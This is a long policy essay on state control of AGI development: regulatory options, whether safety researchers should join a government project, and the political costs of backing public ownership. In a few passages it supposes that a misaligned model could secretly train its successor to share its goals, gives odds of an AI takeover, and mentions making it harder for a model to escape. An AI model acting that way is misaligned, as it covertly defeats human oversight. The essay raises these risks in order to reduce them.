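| Computing quotas | For example, 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research and 5% for everything else | Safety research may also make models more capable |
| Delay on internal use | Labs can automate AI research only with models at least nine months old | Auditors must be able to recognise AI research |
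| Limit on risk | Outside assessors estimate each lab's risk of a catastrophe, and the lab must stay below a maximum | Assessors may be wrong or give in to pressure |

The pause suits an emergency best. Companies can keep serving customers and earning income, so they have less reason to resist than if the government shut down their machines. The delay on internal use addresses a different danger, that a misaligned model will secretly train its successor to share its goals. Researchers would have nine months to study each model before it could help build the next one.

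Even with a limit on risk, these rules might still permit considerable danger. In the AI Futures Project's example, a full-speed intelligence explosion has a 75% chance of ending in an AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. The corresponding limit is roughly 1% per lab per month. If three labs each ran an independent 1% risk every month for a year and a half, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Reducing the takeover risk much further would probably require an agreement with China.

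Partial control is weakest when the government needs to do more than stop AI development. If China were about to overtake the United States, officials might want to pool every lab's chips and researchers. No licence or quota would achieve that, so a merged project has a real advantage for a state that wants to race. But advocates who want the government to have the power to stop development don't need a merger, and a president who refused to stop private labs might well refuse to stop a state project.

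A halt would still need preparation to last. Marsh wants a registry of advanced chips, so that officials know where training could be happening, and equipment that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. Fitting and checking this equipment would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. If the government starts recruiting them only after an alarm, it will have to rely on the labs' word that training has stopped, or send in guards.

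## Should safety researchers join a government AGI program?

Inspecting data centres, testing models and running a state AGI project all require people who understand how advanced AI can go wrong, and few people do. A safety researcher offered a job on a state project could accept it, advise the project with a security clearance while working elsewhere, or stay independent. Safety staff at the frontier labs might not get to choose in advance, because if the government took over their employer, they would already be working for the state and would have to decide whether to leave.

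| Choice | Access to unreleased models | Influence on the project | Freedom to warn the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | Good, at least in the researcher's own area | Direct | Very little |
| Advise with a clearance | Whatever the project chooses to show | By persuasion | Unclassified matters only |
| Stay independent | None, unless a law or contract provides it | Through Congress, the press and published research | Almost complete |

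Advising the program instead of joining it has most of the same drawbacks. Anyone who accepts an American security clearance makes a lifelong promise not to reveal classified information, so an adviser gives up almost as much freedom to speak as an employee and has much less influence. The main advantage is that someone else pays the adviser's salary, which makes it easier to quit.

### What a few insiders could do

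Safety researchers need access to the models. Outsiders can study a released model, but only insiders can find faults in a model that is unfinished or that the project keeps for its own use.

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagines a rushed and careless AI company in which ten employees take misalignment seriously. They have little influence, so their safeguards have to use few resources and make almost no extra work for colleagues, who would otherwise get them removed. Shlegeris sometimes pictures them with 3% of the company's computing power. They could gather evidence of danger, make it harder for a model to escape, and try to produce a model that people could trust with more of the work. He thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

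Some readers of the essay thought this was too hopeful. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost every useful safeguard affects other people's work. This reader guessed that ten safety researchers in a company of a thousand would get about 0.3% of the computing power, because managers would value their work less than other people's. The reader accepted that the ten could check records of what the company's models had done, since that would disrupt little. Another reader warned that the company might stop teams from sharing information, avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move the real work to a small trusted group.

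Those problems would probably be worse in a state project, because classified programmes deliberately limit what each employee knows and vet everyone they hire. But a state project could give its safety staff formal authority, which Shlegeris's ten employees lack. An engineer with a legal right to halt a training run depends much less on colleagues' goodwill. Before accepting a post, a researcher should find out what they could do in it without asking permission.

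If a safety researcher refuses a post, the project may also fill it with someone who cares less about misalignment. Suppose a careful researcher would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points and the likely replacement would cut it by 0.05. Joining would then reduce the risk by an extra 0.15 points. But if the researcher could cut the risk by 0.1 points from outside the project, the advantage of joining would shrink to 0.05 points, and a small increase in the project's speed could add enough risk to cancel it.

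### How joining could do harm

Talented safety researchers can speed up a government AGI program by joining it. A method that gets models to follow instructions reliably makes them safer, but it also makes them more useful to a director who wants fast progress. If an equally good engineer would have developed the method anyway, the researcher adds no speed by joining, so the replacement argument applies to this harm as well as to the benefits. The researchers who are hardest to replace can do the most good inside the program, but they can also speed it up the most. Monitoring and testing probably carry less of this risk than work on training.

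Insiders also lend a project legitimacy, and famous critics of AI lend much more than unknown engineers. A state AGI project that had hired such critics could point to them when others protested, whether or not it took their advice, much as the government could point to its physicist advisers in 1945.

Leaving gets harder with time. After two years, a researcher may have close friends on the team and a record of work that no outside employer can examine. They will also usually have another safeguard to finish. If the project has absorbed every frontier lab, nobody else offers similar work.

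### Joseph Rotblat's decision

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in England, did early research on the atomic bomb with James Chadwick and followed him to Los Alamos in 1944. He had convinced himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Germany from using one. He wrote in a 1985 essay for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quoted in the blog post *Leaving the Manhatten Project* (2005), that he had never imagined they would use it, even against Germany.

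Rotblat had doubts from the beginning. In the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he recalls thinking that his reason for coming didn't really justify his presence, but he couldn't be sure the Germans wouldn't find a shortcut. He kept working, unhappily, until he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its project long before. Then he resigned and returned to England.

The authorities made leaving unpleasant for him. *Rotblat* (2009) recounts that they had a thick dossier accusing him of spying and of arranging his return with a contact in Santa Fe, and that his belongings disappeared on the train home. The authorities also forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

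Nobody else left for the same reason. In his essay, Rotblat suggests that many stayed because they were curious and wanted to see whether the bomb worked before they argued about its use. Others thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should have stopped but feared for their careers. He believed most of the scientists had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide what to do with the results.

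AI researchers would have similar reasons to stay. There will always be a more capable model about to finish training, and someone who joined to keep China from getting AGI first may never be able to rule out a secret Chinese project. Rotblat had joined for a single, definite reason and could recognise when it no longer applied, which will be harder for someone who joins "to help make it safe".

Rotblat's resignation did not slow the bomb's development. Someone who leaves alone and cannot explain why gives colleagues little reason to follow. Rotblat had more influence afterwards as a founder of the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with the organisation.

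### Private labs also restrict dissent

A researcher who turns down a state project may end up at a company that punishes people for speaking out. In 2024, departing OpenAI staff risked losing their equity if they didn't sign an exit agreement within sixty days. That June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a letter asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of the signatories were anonymous.

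On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them. According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), OpenAI told Korbak in a meeting, with nothing in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He responded, "Talking to METR was my job." NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he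 denies.

Wang says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni explain in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that the executive had shared the inbox for recruiting and that IT failed to remove Wang's access when asked. When Wang opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

OpenAI says its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had repeatedly broken its policies on sensitive information, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also says it agrees with the researchers' recommendations, which include giving outside auditors a permanent place in the company and setting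 clear rules for working with them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished dissent or enforced a reasonable rule. The effect on remaining staff may be similar either way, because they don't know which conversations could get them fired.

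The law might not have protected the three. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the policy organisation LawAI, says California protects whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or people inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He thinks disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have that protection.

Still, within a week of the news breaking, the three had published a four-page letter about their employer, and a congressman had promised to demand answers from OpenAI. In a classified project, publishing a similar letter might have been a crime. The field also has several employers. Korbak previously worked at Anthropic, and Balesni at the evaluator Apollo Research. NPR mentions another researcher, who resigned from Anthropic partly because of the Hugging Face hack and whose public warnings caught lawmakers' attention. So private labs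 are a worse baseline than their publicity suggests, but their employees are still much freer to object than they would be in a classified project.

### Working for a government AI institute

The closest existing jobs are at the American and British institutes that test AI models. The American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department and has recently offered little independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre had also stopped publishing its findings on models, and in August Congress began asking why.

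America's AI safety agency lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns left in April, within a week of taking the job. According to a Washington Post report relayed by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, the administration pushed Burns out over earlier work at Anthropic, a company the administration was then fighting. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and no reason was public at the time (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Burns's case suggests that a researcher's former employer may matter as much to a state project as the researcher's views.

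Money also limits CAISSI, which gets $10 million a year, enough for only 20 people if each costs $500,000 including offices and computing. Frontier labs can offer a senior researcher much more than that. Some observers think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and funding, so the new arrangement may have some benefits for its staff. A state AGI project could presumably pay well, but it would face much more political pressure because it would build the technology as well as test it.

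Britain's institute has about eight times CAISI's budget. Wang led a team there before returning to OpenAI in 2025, so a government post needn't end a career in industry. But a post might end one if it involved secrets that other employers couldn't safely let the researcher use.

### Conditions to settle before joining

A researcher has the most bargaining power before signing anything. The conditions below would be worth asking for, although a government could avoid most of them.

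| Condition | Example | How far anyone could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Exit rights | Six months' pay after resigning, and an agreed public statement | A contract could secure the pay, but the project might still try to classify the statement |
| Reporting channels | Direct access to an inspector general and a named congressional committee | Fairly well if a statute provides it, though courts seldom overturn the loss of a clearance |
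| Access to evidence | Logs and test results for every model, including unfinished ones | Poorly, but the researcher would notice a breach |
| Limits on work | Monitoring and testing only | The researcher can refuse other tasks and risk dismissal |
| Resignation triggers | Leave if managers restart a halted run without a safety case | Only the researcher can enforce these |

The public statement could be a single sentence: "I resigned because the project broke a condition I set before joining." It reveals no secrets and would have told Rotblat's colleagues more than he was free to tell them. The project's managers should approve the wording before the researcher starts, because they will be less willing to do so during a dispute.

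Researchers who join should list in advance the events that would make them resign, since their idea of what counts as reckless may shift after a year inside. Good examples are outside evaluators losing access for more than thirty days, or the oversight board having too few members to vote. People outside the program can observe both, so a researcher could give the list to a friend without a clearance and ask for a call when one occurs. The list should also include the original reason for joining and the evidence that would show it no longer applies.

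The main argument for joining makes it hard to resign when one of these triggers is met. If ten safety staff are much better than zero, the last two are extremely valuable, and each resignation gives the remaining staff a better reason to stay. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff. That advice may be sound in each case, but managers have little reason to listen to safety staff who they know will never leave.

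A joint promise to resign would give managers more reason to listen. If twelve of the fifteen people who can run the safety tests will leave over the same event, ignoring them could delay the project by months. But security officers may treat such a pact as a conspiracy, and nobody can force the members to keep it. Researchers should also save enough to live on for a while, because they can't credibly promise to resign if they can't afford to.

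### If most of the field joined

Shlegeris expects far more people worried about catastrophic risk to be outside a careless developer than inside it, and wants the outsiders to produce research that the insiders can use. Heavy recruitment by a government project could reverse that balance. If there were 1,000 experienced safety researchers and 900 joined, the other 100 would have to do all the independent research, staff the outside evaluators, advise Congress and fill any oversight board.

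Later recruits would also probably add less than the first. If the value of a safety staff grew with the square root of its size, ten people would provide about a tenth as much value as 900. The real relationship is unknown, and a large project might need a hundred safety staff to keep up with its models, but it seems unlikely to need nearly every safety researcher.

Each researcher might still have a good reason to join the program, because someone deciding alone can't see how many others are about to join. Safety organisations could agree in advance to keep some of their teams without security clearances. They might send engineers who are good at monitoring models, and keep their best-known critics and most experienced independent evaluators outside the program, since the value of these people depends on being free to disagree with it publicly.

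## What would backing state control cost politically?

Safety researchers who stay outside a government project will need allies in Congress, at the labs and among voters, and what they say about state control affects which allies they can win. In 2026 public ownership of AI gained support on the left and from a Republican president. But most of its new supporters want to distribute AI's profits, and few talk about alignment.

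### Senator Sanders's bill

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders made the most detailed proposal. He argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should benefit from the wealth it produces. His bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, covers any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or advanced robots.

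Each company would issue free shares to the government until the government held half of the company's stock. A company with 100 million shares would create another 100 million, which would roughly halve the value of each existing share. If it later gave shares to staff, it would have to give the government the same number. The government would get the same mix of share classes as the existing owners, so founders couldn't keep control through shares with extra votes. Founders with 98% of the votes, for example, would be left with 49%.

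A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose its directors. With half the votes, it could block any decision that needs a shareholder majority, but couldn't pass one if all the other owners objected. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office presents this as a way for the public to slow AI down. Roll Call judges the bill unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress (*Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026).

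Some of the bill's terms would help safety advocates. The commission must promote public safety, along with worker welfare, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. One seat is reserved for someone with AI experience, and another for a representative of public safety or national security. But the bill doesn't require the commission to prevent a loss of control over AI. It also lets the president remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, but that protection probably won't hold after the Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission.

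A clause meant to protect competition could also make it harder for the commission to slow AI development. The clause bars the commission from using its votes in rival companies to coordinate their competitive conduct. If the commission voted to delay the next training run at both OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies' lawyers could argue that it had violated the clause. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* makes the opposite complaint, that government directors with the same goals on every board would coordinate the companies despite the clause. Safety advocates would need an exception to the clause, because they see slowing every lab at once as one of the best uses of the commission's votes.

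### The administration's interest in stakes

President Trump has given different reasons for wanting a public stake. In June 2026 he said the American public could become "a partner" of the AI companies and would then like AI better, as Ma reports. In early July OpenAI was in preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026). Other leading labs would also contribute 5% to a fund, which might pay dividends as Alaska's oil fund does. An arrangement of that size would probably need an act of Congress.

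Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (2026) contrasts OpenAI's plan for donated shares with Senator Bernie Sanders's compulsory transfer. It is unclear how voluntary a donation would be. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), describes the talks as Trump demanding a cut in return for not attacking the companies. Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), suspect that the executives expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up. On either account, the companies would be trading equity for gentler treatment, which is a bad sign for anyone who wants the government to be strict with them.

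### Why a stake need not bring control over safety

An ordinary 5% shareholder can't stop a training run, but a government's power over a company depends more on the terms attached to its shares than on how many it has. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the administration used a special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. That stake gave the administration real control, but using it to keep a plant open is little evidence of how the administration would use a stake in an AI lab.

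A stake also gives the government a reason to want AI companies to grow. Sanders's bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value each year. For a $7 trillion fund, that is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 per person, which matches Sanders's estimate of the first payments. The fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, but Sanders told reporters that many AI firms aren't yet profitable. If a pause in training halved the companies' value, payments would fall to about $500 per person. A family of four would lose $2,000 a year, and constituents would complain to members of Congress who had supported the pause.

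Nathan Sanders and Schneier make this argument from the left. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and they see no sign that this has made the companies greener. They think it has made the Norwegian government less willing to act on climate change. In their view, American public pension funds also put returns first. These examples are suggestive, but managers with a duty to earn money may act differently from managers with a legal duty to protect the public.

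The senator's bill would address part of the problem by letting government directors put public safety ahead of profit without being sued for it. It would do nothing about politicians who want the payments to continue.

Advocates who like the idea of public ownership could ask for the reverse of OpenAI's offer, a single share that pays no dividends but carries a veto over large training runs. The government would then have control without a financial interest in growth, but it could still use the veto against a company the president disliked.

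### Allies on the left

The left's case for public ownership begins with concerns about jobs and power. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* argues that if tech executives are right about the damage their products will do to people's livelihoods, they can hardly complain when the public takes a share of their companies. It also argues that the case for going further than Senator Sanders is stronger than most people realise.

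In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Spencer Ackerman (2026) wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without compensating their owners. He calls this a question of sovereignty. Many people who saw a summary of an earlier column thought he was proposing a bailout, and a reader pointed out that France had paid its industries handsomely when it nationalized them in the 1980s. Ackerman was misunderstood even though he calls the owners "oligarchs", so safety advocates who endorse "state control" should expect people to think they support a policy they don't.

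Ackerman would also be an awkward ally. He takes AI's dangers seriously, but he wonders whether the labs' talk of extinction is fraud meant to inflate their share prices. He accuses researchers who keep building a technology they think might kill everyone of "capitalist nihilism", and names Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Many safety researchers work at labs for reasons similar to Hubinger's.

Schneier and Sanders returned to the subject in August and proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them. Teams that develop models would become something like national laboratories, and local or regional public utilities would run the data centres. Staff would get civil-service pay. The new agencies would aim to make AI useful and give up on AGI, which Schneier and Sanders call a "fanciful" goal. Barnett and Scher of MIRI, who want a halt, might welcome an agency that didn't try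 to build AGI. But people who think AGI is a fantasy have little reason to fund alignment research or support a treaty against building AGI.

Advocates and the left could work together on a particular bill, especially one that gave the public votes on corporate boards and required companies to publish test results. They would have more trouble agreeing on what to do with a lab once the public owned it.

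### Allies advocates could lose

**Free-market conservatives.** R Street opposes both outright government ownership and "soft" nationalization, in which the government takes stakes in companies, because it thinks officials would pick winners and companies would compete for political favours. It borrows an argument from the economist Alfred Kahn, who regulated airline fares and routes in the 1970s and thought that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to protect its existing companies. Huddleston and DeHaven of the Cato Institute add that a regulator might go easy on a company the government part-owned, and that a government investing in the early internet might have backed MySpace.

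These groups also dislike licensing, so advocates who want it have already lost much of the groups' support. Republican legislators are the greater worry. A bill usually needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and one party rarely holds that many. If advocates become known for supporting nationalization, opponents can attack an ordinary testing bill as the first step towards what R Street calls "AI socialism".

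Civil libertarians are natural allies on whistleblowing and official secrecy, and some of them supported Anthropic in court against the Pentagon. But they would find it hard to support the state running the models people ask for information and advice. R Street quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation, as fearing that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge itself". Huddleston and DeHaven ask whether even a partial government stake would help officials access users' data. An independent board for training runs wouldn't resolve either worry, because its members would judge whether a model was dangerous, not what it told people about the president.

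**The labs and their staff.** OpenAI has offered shares, so endorsing a small public stake might not hurt advocates' relations with its executives. Endorsing a merger or a 50% transfer is more likely to alienate people at the labs. An engineer with $2 million in shares would lose about $1 million under the senator's bill, and probably more under Ackerman's plan. Some of the lab employees who asked the government in July to help pace AI research would accept the loss for the sake of safety, but advocates who depend on insiders' warnings shouldn't assume that they all would.

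**Open-source developers.** The $200 million threshold in the senator's bill would exempt small developers. A state AGI project would worry them more, since it would keep its weights secret and its supporters might want to stop anyone else from publishing powerful models. Schneier and Sanders promise that public models would be open and transparent, but openness suits a public research lab much better than a project that guards against Chinese spies. Advocates who want limits on open weights have already upset many of these developers. By backing state control, these advocates would also risk losing the developers who support publishing safety tests and giving academics more computing power.

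**Foreign partners.** Foreign shareholders would lose half their stakes like everyone else, and the bill has rules to stop companies from escaping the tax by moving abroad. European officials who already hesitate to rely on American companies might be even warier of companies half owned by Washington. Advocates also need foreigners to trust them. A researcher who had campaigned for an American state project would find it harder to persuade Chinese scientists that a proposed slowdown was sincere. Endorsing a project shared with allies would do less harm in Europe, but perhaps just as much in China.

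### What the public wants

Public ownership polls well, though the results depend heavily on the question. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) polled 1,690 adults on a stock transfer and on who should settle disputes over safety. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a poll taken two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) covered a government investment fund without mentioning AI. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* covers safety rules that don't involve ownership.

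| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | 849 adults | "A Senator" proposed making AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public" | 69% support |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 841 adults | The same, naming Senator Bernie Sanders | 64% support |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Who should generally have the final say in AI safety disputes | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |
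| ITIF, February 2026 | 1,976 adults | Using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply | 35% support, 45% oppose |
| Napolitan News Service, February 2025 | 1,000 registered voters | Creating a "sovereign wealth investment fund owned by the federal government" | 36% favour, 37% oppose, 27% not sure |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI | 86% want one |

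None of these questions is about whether the government should run the labs, merge them or build AGI. The stock-transfer question comes closest, but it describes a fund "owned by the American public" without mentioning government control, and it had no "not sure" option. Support was much lower in the Napolitan poll, which included that option and mentioned the federal government, although that poll was older and described a different fund. The ITIF result suggests that people prefer owning AI companies to coercing them.

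Support was five points lower when the senator was named, though chance alone could produce a gap of that size with samples this small. Among Republicans, support fell further, from 59% to 48%, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Advocates who want Republican support would do better with a bill with sponsors from both parties.

People don't trust the government much either. The Next Web (2026) reports a Pew survey in which 67% of Americans had little or no confidence that the government could regulate AI effectively, while 59% doubted that companies would develop it responsibly. Yet in Verasight's survey, 30% preferred the government as a judge of a model's safety, 14% preferred Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough. Someone can doubt that officials are competent and still prefer them to a company judging its own product.

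Advocates can side with public opinion without endorsing a transfer of AI company stock to the state. Support for an off switch was 88% among Democrats and 83% among Republicans. In Verasight's survey, 81% would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk". The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65% of 1,330 adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. However, respondents approve many rules that require no sacrifice from them, so these results don't show how hard anyone would fight for an off switch.

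The money might still make voters care more. In July, Verasight offered 1,000 adults seven policy ideas (*Americans want policymakers to focus on AI*, 2026), and the most popular, chosen by 39.9%, was taxing AI companies and data centres to pay everyone a dividend. But Blue Rose Research (2026) concluded from its own work that the public wants protection and fairness and isn't asking the government to run the industry "or hand out checks". If Verasight is right, a safety bill with a dividend could attract people who would never campaign about alignment. A tax could fund that dividend without making the government a shareholder, although the Treasury would still lose revenue if AI companies shrank.

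### Being tied to one administration

Opinions about who should control AI partly depend on who is in power. In 2024, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center. By February 2026, with Trump in office, Democrats were the more sceptical party. OpenAI's reputation also became more partisan. Axios (2026) reports that Republicans rated the company one point higher than Democrats did in 2024, and 12 points higher two years later. Masnick notes that venture capitalists who were furious about Biden's mild, mostly voluntary AI policies have not objected to Trump's interest in taking shares.

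Trump's statements changed within weeks. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

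His policy changed less than his language. Throughout this period he accepted no binding limit on what a lab may train, and he kept returning to the race with China. An advocate who took the November remark about guardrails as a change in his position would have been disappointed within three weeks, but giving up on him in September would have meant missing the chance to advise a new task force.

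A state AGI project would also have to survive elections. If AGI took until 2035, the project would span two presidential elections. If each had an even chance of changing the party in power, the chance of one party holding the White House throughout would be only one in four. A new president might cancel the project, as Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

Advocates would be worse off if the next president kept the project but removed them. The new administration would inherit the merged labs, the chips and the weights, and could see the safety staff as loyal to the last president. Collin Burns's reported removal over earlier work at Anthropic suggests that close ties to a defeated president could easily be disqualifying. Opponents face a smaller version of this risk, because if they oppose the project mainly out of distrust of Trump, his successor's supporters may ask why they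 still object.

### Endorsing, opposing or saying nothing

| Public position | Likely gains | Likely costs | If a project starts anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorse it | A hearing from officials who want one, and some allies on the left | Libertarians, many lab staff, some foreign partners | Advocates may help design it, but share the blame for its failures |
| Oppose it | Trust from civil libertarians and from people who fear the president | Access to the officials planning it | Advocates can criticise freely, but may have no say in the design |
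| Say nothing | Working relationships with all sides | Influence while the law is still open to change | Advocates can offer advice, but have built no support for their terms |

Endorsing state control does an organisation political damage early, and that damage is hard to undo. Civil libertarians who stop working with it in 2027 may not return just because the project is cancelled in 2029. The benefits depend on officials keeping their promises. Opposition is easier to reverse, since an opponent who later accepts a well-designed project looks open to persuasion, while an endorser who turns against a bad one looks naive. But opposition hurts advocates most when officials have already decided to go ahead and are choosing whom to consult.

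Staying silent on who should own the labs suits a technical group that tests models for any government that asks. It is less practical for a well-known campaigning organisation, because journalists will ask for its view and critics will attribute one to it if it refuses to answer. An organisation that takes no position on ownership could still campaign for safety measures such as an off switch.

Different organisations could take different positions, so that some safety advocates were on good terms with whoever won. This would protect the field only if outsiders distinguished between the organisations. Hegseth's attack on effective altruism during the Anthropic dispute suggests that they may not, and a politician angry about one group's endorsement may hold it against groups that never signed it.
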